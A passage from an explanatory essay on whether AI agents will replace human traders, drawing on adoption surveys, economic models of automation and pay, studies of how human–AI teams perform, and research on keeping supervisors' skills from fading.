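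Fund managers describe a similar limit. The consulting firm Mercer surveyed 131 of them in February and March 2026, according to InvestmentNews' *Most asset managers are using AI*. It found that 55% of the firms used AI in the investment process for at least one strategy, but most used it to speed up existing work or to assist people. Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* reported that all three firms were expanding their use of AI in research and operations while warning against relying on it too much.

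Lyudvig (2026) reports in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* that nearly half of the firms in another survey regularly used generative AI by November, though with limited autonomy. Such figures are hard to interpret because, according to Alexander and Xiao (2026) in *An agentic bank?*, the industry has no clear definition of AI adoption and no agreed way to measure whether it pays off. They advise skepticism about banks' claims.

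The traders St. Clair interviewed in November 2026 thought that agentic traders were "a long way off", though they have a stake in the answer. The results above partly support their view, since none of the live agents showed that it could beat the market.

But many traders at fund companies don't choose investments. They carry out orders chosen by a fund manager, and an agent could replace them by doing this equally well for less money, without generating any alpha. None of these studies compared an agent's trading costs with a human trader's, so the traders' prediction is still untested for the work that matters most to them.

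Some of their managers expect a faster change. *AI could shrink trader roles* quotes one who asks whether a firm would rather have ten traders or eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager, which would mean two people instead of ten. Senior staff at DekaBank and BNP Paribas Asset Management saw hedging, bond markets and managing risk positions as the areas most ready for this change. These managers have an interest too, because they would save on salaries.

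Alex Svanevik, who runs the crypto data company Nansen, told Ang (2026) in *Who's trading your crypto?* that he expects most people to trade through agents by 2028 instead of clicking buttons on a screen. That could happen even if agents earn no more than their owners would have by trading themselves.

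## Does this history show where people will keep an edge over AI agents?

Even if AI agents became better than people at every part of trading, comparative advantage might still give firms a reason to employ people. People have a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other output to do it than AI agents would, even if the agents do it better.

Suppose a machine can write 100 summaries of company reports or complete 10 negotiations in an hour, while a person can write one summary or complete five negotiations. The machine is faster at both tasks, but each negotiation it completes means 10 fewer summaries, while each one the person completes means only a fifth of a summary less. The table shows what a firm gets from one hour of each if it needs five negotiations.

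| Who negotiates | Negotiations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| The person | 5 | 100 |
| The machine, for half an hour | 5 | 51 |

The person should negotiate as long as the firm's machine hours are limited. But if the firm can buy another machine hour for $1, the machine can complete 10 more negotiations at 10 cents each. No firm would then pay a person more than 10 cents a negotiation, or 50 cents an hour. If machine hours were so scarce that each one cost $1,000, the same person could earn up to $500 an hour for the same work. Comparative advantage therefore protects the person's task, but it protects their pay only while machine capacity is scarce. At 50 cents an hour, most people would refuse the job, and the machine would do the negotiating too.

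People can also lose a task because of the steps around it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) shows this with a model of jobs made up of several steps. Suppose a person at a bond dealer takes four minutes to price a bond and would take five to check an AI's price. An AI then drafts the reply to the customer, which a person takes six minutes to check. If the person prices the bond, the two steps take 10 minutes of human time. If the AI does both steps and the person checks only the finished reply, they take six minutes, or 7.5 if the AI gets one reply in five wrong and has to start again. The firm saves time by giving the pricing to the AI, even though the person is quicker at that step alone. The paper proves that this can happen however large the person's advantage on that step is.

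### Why economists disagree about the work that remains

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) extends the limit on pay to a whole economy. Restrepo assumes that computers will eventually be able to do all valuable work with a finite amount of computing capacity, and that this capacity will keep growing. He separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and crafts. In his model, computers take on all the bottleneck work, though some people may do it alongside them. Each person earns at most the value of the computing capacity needed to replace them, and workers' share of national income falls toward zero.

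This seems to contradict comparative advantage, which many people take to mean that people and machines should each specialize. But if only people did one essential task, their output would stay the same while the machines' output grew, and that task would hold back the whole economy. It would then be profitable to use machines for that task too. In the negotiation example, the machine also ends up doing both tasks once its hours are cheap, and its cost sets the price of a negotiation.

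Restrepo, who sits on an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, argues that a limit on pay need not make workers poorer. If their total pay fell below its pre-AI level, a group of them could set up a separate economy without AI and earn their old wages. He notes that this argument fails if the separate economy has to compete with the AI economy for scarce resources such as land and energy.

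Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, reach a better result for experts. In their model, workers handle problems and pass the ones they can't solve to someone who knows more. The number of workers that one expert can support is

n = 1 / [h × (1 − z)],

where z is the share of problems that a worker solves alone, and h is the share of the expert's time that each question takes up. If h is 0.5 and workers solve 80% of problems alone, an expert can support 10 of them. If the expert switches to AI agents that solve 90%, the number rises to 20. The most knowledgeable people therefore gain from AI agents that can work on their own, while people who know about as much as the AI always lose. The result assumes that computing capacity is plentiful and that the AI knows less than the best people. When Ide and Talamàs let the AI match the best people, those people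 lost too.

A third group of economists expects people and machines to keep raising the value of each other's work. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a job as a set of tasks that all have to go well, so doing one badly spoils the rest. Suppose, for simplicity, that the value of a banker's day is the quality of the paperwork times the quality of the negotiating, and each quality equals the hours spent on it. A banker who spends four hours on each produces 4 × 4 = 16. If a machine does the paperwork as well as the banker did, the banker can negotiate for all eight hours and the day is worth 4 × 8 = 32. Labor income can rise this way as long as automation is only partial.

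Gans cautions in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that once firms could realistically automate the whole job, the effect on pay is hard to predict. The banker's work may be worth more than before, but the firm also has a better alternative to employing the banker. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, applies a similar idea to economic growth and expects the "weak links" that people still handle to delay the large gains from AI.

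In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), by Imas, Koh and Legg of Google DeepMind, the outcome changes as AI improves. Their example has 12 specialists and two coordinators, who are poor at the specialists' tasks but help others work together. The table gives the workers' pay as a multiple of the cost of running one copy of an AI.

| | Specialists | Coordinators |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 4.15 | 2.41 |
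| AI matches the average person working alone | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| AI beats everyone at the tasks but coordinates no better than before | 0.39 | 0.48 |

In the second row, all 14 people still have jobs, but their pay falls because firms can copy the AI while the number of skilled people is fixed. The price of what they make also falls by about a third, so specialists can still buy about as much of it as before, but coordinators can buy less. In the third row, coordinators earn more than specialists because they make large numbers of capable AI copies more productive. Once AI copies coordinate well enough that larger teams always produce more per member, some coordinators lose their jobs. These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts, but they suggest that a trader who moves from placing orders to directing agents may be well paid for a time without having a permanent advantage.

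These economists differ mainly in whether they assume machines will be able to do every essential task at an affordable cost. Restrepo assumes they will. The experts in Ide and Talamàs's model and the banker in Gans and Goldfarb's gain because machines still can't do some essential work. The history of trading can't settle this question, because no past trading system could do everything a trader does, but it can help show what kinds of work people kept longest.

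### Five features of the work that people kept

| Feature | How long people kept the work | What ended or weakened their advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Thin data | Most trading in the safer corporate bonds until about 2026; older Treasury notes still | Electronic auctions, public price reports and trades in baskets of bonds |
| Private information | Until somebody collected and sold it; meetings with executives still | Public price reports and satellite images |
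| Trust | Weaker on New York's stock exchange floor after 2006; bond dealers still reward regular customers | Fewer repeated dealings between the same people |
| Accountability | Still | Nothing so far, though a change in the law could |
| Rare events | Visible in data up to 2018, before recent AI models | More examples for programs to learn from |

As far as anyone can measure, people kept their edge longest where data was scarce. Much of that work then moved to auctions and basket trades that needed less of their skill, rather than to programs that had learned it. Scarce data was therefore a good guide to which tasks people would lose late, but a poor guide to which they would never lose.

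Private information gave people an edge for as long as its owners controlled access to it. Parking-lot counts and bond prices lost their value to insiders once anyone could buy the counts or look up the prices. Information that somebody chooses to share, as executives do in meetings, has kept its value longer.

The evidence on trust shows that customers benefit from dealing repeatedly with the same partner, but it doesn't show that the partner must be human. An AI agent that kept its identity and its record for years could earn a regular customer's discount from a bond dealer, if the law and the dealer allowed it.

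Accountability is different because better AI doesn't directly weaken it. The fines that followed the market failures protect people's role as supervisors by giving firms a reason to keep them in charge, but the fines aren't evidence that people supervise well.

The evidence for a human edge is weakest for rare events. The analysts' results on distressed companies and the fund managers' results in recessions support such an edge, but the market failures are evidence against it. An event too rare for a program to have learned from can also be too rare for a person to have practiced handling.

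These five features fit the record partly because they were drawn from it. Many jobs also have several of them at once. Trading a distressed company's loans, for example, involves a thin market, private information and a rare event, so the history of that job can't show which feature kept people in it. A fairer test would be to rate today's trading tasks on each feature and check in a few years which tasks agents have taken over.

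Outside trading, *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) gives a similar list. It argues that AI puts less pressure on pay where errors are costly, where practical knowledge is hard to evaluate, where the law requires a responsible person, or where buyers will pay more for human work. The last condition rarely holds in trading, because a share is the same whoever sold it. The history of trading may therefore understate how long people will keep work such as teaching or live performance.

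### How AI agents differ from the algorithms of the past

Earlier trading programs needed someone to turn a skill into rules or numbers. Ide and Talamàs point out that modern AI can learn skills from examples, including ones people can't fully explain, and that firms can then run those skills on any number of computers. An agent can read a loan contract, call a possible seller and reply to an offer. Soft information protected brokers and loan officers from older programs, but it may not protect them from agents for as long.

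People have long kept their hold on thinly traded markets partly because a specially built program would trade too rarely there to pay for itself. Ide and Talamàs note that general-purpose models can switch between tasks with little extra training. If that makes it cheap for agents to handle a bond that trades twice a month, people will lose that advantage.

The poor trading results of today's agents are weak evidence on either point. The agents tested by Barton and colleagues and by Wang chose investments and placed orders, but did not have to win over a reluctant seller. AI systems are still weak at working with others, however. In research from 2025 that Imas and colleagues summarize, teams of AI agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks, for reasons such as losing information when one agent handed work to another. Negotiators also have to keep track of what each side knows and wants.

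Trading is also unusual in how much depends on a tiny advantage. An order book gives the trade to the best price, even if it is better by only a cent. On a $100 million order, one basis point (0.01%) is worth $10,000, so a fund may pay for a person who is slightly better than a program. In most other work, customers don't notice a difference that small. Clients can stay for years with an accountant who is slightly worse than a program, and they may leave a slightly better one if the program costs a tenth as much. In other work, price, convenience and habit probably matter more than who performs best.

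The gains from a better machine also last longer outside trading. The early lead of AI-driven hedge funds faded, but a better medical diagnosis remains useful when every hospital can make it. People who do such work face competition from a machine whose advantage doesn't shrink as more employers adopt it.

Most work is also harder to check than a trade, whose result appears in an account within minutes or days. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which the cost of automating work falls quickly, while the cost of checking it falls slowly because checking takes human time and experience. They expect people who can check AI's work, and people or firms willing to take legal responsibility for it, to become scarce and valuable. This is a theory, not a finding, but it gives accountability more weight than the trading record alone does. The theory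 also implies that firms under competitive pressure may skip the checks, because they keep the profits while others bear part of the damage.

Finally, governments can preserve or remove a human role, whatever the technology can do. A federal rule hastened the decline of New York's trading floor, while the exchange's own rules kept business with the remaining brokers. The EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In Ide and Talamàs's model, a rule that lets AI advise people but not work alone helps the least knowledgeable workers most, because AI answers their questions without competing for their jobs. The rule also reduces total output and leaves the most knowledgeable people worse off than fully independent AI would.

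### Do people and AI do better together?

Many firms hope to avoid choosing between people and machines by pairing them. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reviewed 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that had tested such pairs. They put the results on a common scale:

g = (average score of people with AI − average score of the comparison group) / standard deviation.

People with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means that people with AI scored 2.3 points lower than whichever did better alone.

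Using AI usually improved people's results on tasks where they already beat it, but on tasks where the AI was better, people usually made its results worse. According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), in one experiment an AI alone judged correctly 73% of the time, people using the AI 69%, and people alone 55%. The task was to detect fake reviews, according to Clark's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (2024). People who were bad at spotting fakes were probably also bad at spotting the AI's mistakes.

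Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the review found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, so the 2024 result is better read as a finding about earlier systems.

In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the exercise using only experiments with generative AI. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted 1,955 results from 420 of them. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few experiments had tested the AI alone. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, so errors by the agents may remain.

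This comparison is harder to pass than a test of whether a person and a machine together beat the machine alone. If people score 80, the AI 60 and the pair 75, the pair trails the better of the two by 5 points, but the person has added 15 points to the AI's score. Picking the higher of two measured averages also favors whichever benefited from luck. Neither point changes the conclusion for cases in which the AI was better alone, and the trading record suggests that these are common in busy markets.

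In AutoAnalysis, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though the experiments differed in other ways too. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyzed 74 studies from the 2024 review and found tentative signs that pairs did better when people learned how their past decisions had turned out. AI explanations were associated with better results when people got this feedback and worse results when they didn't. Traders usually get such feedback quickly, but people who watch for rare disasters seldom do.

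People and AI can also do better when neither has to overrule the other. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than either kind alone, because the two made different mistakes that partly canceled out. The best analyst forecasts in Cao and colleagues' study similarly came from a program that combined human and machine predictions. These results suggest that people add more by contributing an independent opinion than by approving or rejecting a machine's decision after seeing it.

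### Can supervisors keep their skill?

An independent opinion is useful only while the person can still do the work. The most direct evidence comes from a medical study described in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026). Doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their hospitals introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterward. The doctors may have lost skill, but the study did not assign AI at random, so the drop could also reflect changes in the patients or the doctors' effort. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the finding contested and notes that an earlier randomized trial found no benefit from this kind of AI assistance.

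Research on airline pilots found that those who rely on automation mostly keep their manual control skills but become worse at working out what has gone wrong and deciding what to do next. Supervisors of trading programs depend mainly on those thinking skills. Stopping a program takes one click, but recognizing within minutes that the program, not the market, is wrong is hard.

Gan and Gan modeled an organization that uses both an automated checker and human staff to find errors. Each period, the organization decides how much practice to pay for, taking into account that unused skill fades. The table compares a weaker checker with a stronger one, using Gan and Gan's illustrative numbers.

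| Errors detected | With the weaker checker | With the stronger checker |
|---|---|---|
| While the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| When the checker first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

The stronger checker leaves people with so little to add that the organization stops paying for routine practice. This is a reasonable choice for the managers in the model, because skipping practice reduces their expected costs. The organization starts retraining when the checker fails, and within ten periods it detects almost as many errors as it would have with the weaker checker, but a firm in Knight's position can't wait that long.

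Their model also shows how much spare skill an organization needs. Suppose skill fades by 10% each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. The existing skill then has to last through three rounds of fading, so an organization that must never fall below a level of 1 has to start with

1 / 0.9³ = 1.372,

or 37% more than the minimum. An organization can make up some of a shortfall by accepting more false alarms. In the illustration, letting the false-alarm rate rise from 5% to 20% during a failure raised detection from 21.5% to 50.6% with no extra skill. For an exchange, that would mean halting trading more readily whenever its automatic controls were down, and accepting that some of the halts would prove unnecessary.

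Other industries require a minimum amount of practice. To keep an active license, a US nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter and pass a test every year. An operator who falls short must work 40 supervised hours before returning. US airline pilots need three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. The trading rules described earlier require written assessments and certificates but no hours of manual trading. A similar rule for trading could require supervisors to handle orders themselves for a few days each quarter, though nobody has shown how much practice would be enough.

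Practice can preserve supervisors' existing skills, but it can't train their successors. Catalini and colleagues warn that firms automate the junior work through which people used to become experts, and that senior staff speed up this automation when they record their knowledge as training data for AI. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, shows that automation could disrupt the training of new experts even if firms hired as many beginners as before. In his model, beginners learn practical skills by working alongside experts. Automation raises output when firms adopt it, but it can slow later growth if it moves beginners away from the best experts. Ide and Talamàs cite research on investment banks in which junior analysts had less and less contact with senior partners as AI took over tasks they had once done together.

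Catalini and colleagues also see AI as a remedy, because simulated practice could build expertise faster than ordinary work does. A trainee could face a hundred simulated market crises in a month, far more than a trader sees in a career. Whether the skill carries over to real emergencies probably depends on how closely the simulations resemble the next real crisis. The London Metal Exchange's night staff had trained for a different kind of crisis from the one they faced.

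Firms will also compare the cost of training with what they get from it. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a company that keeps a worker involved even though the AI would do better, giving up some output now in return for skill it may need later. Suppose a bank lets a junior trader handle $2 million of orders a day by hand, which costs 5 basis points more than using an algorithm. The bank spends an extra $1,000 a day, or about $250,000 a year, on top of the trader's salary. If the trader then leaves, the next employer gets the skill without having paid for it.
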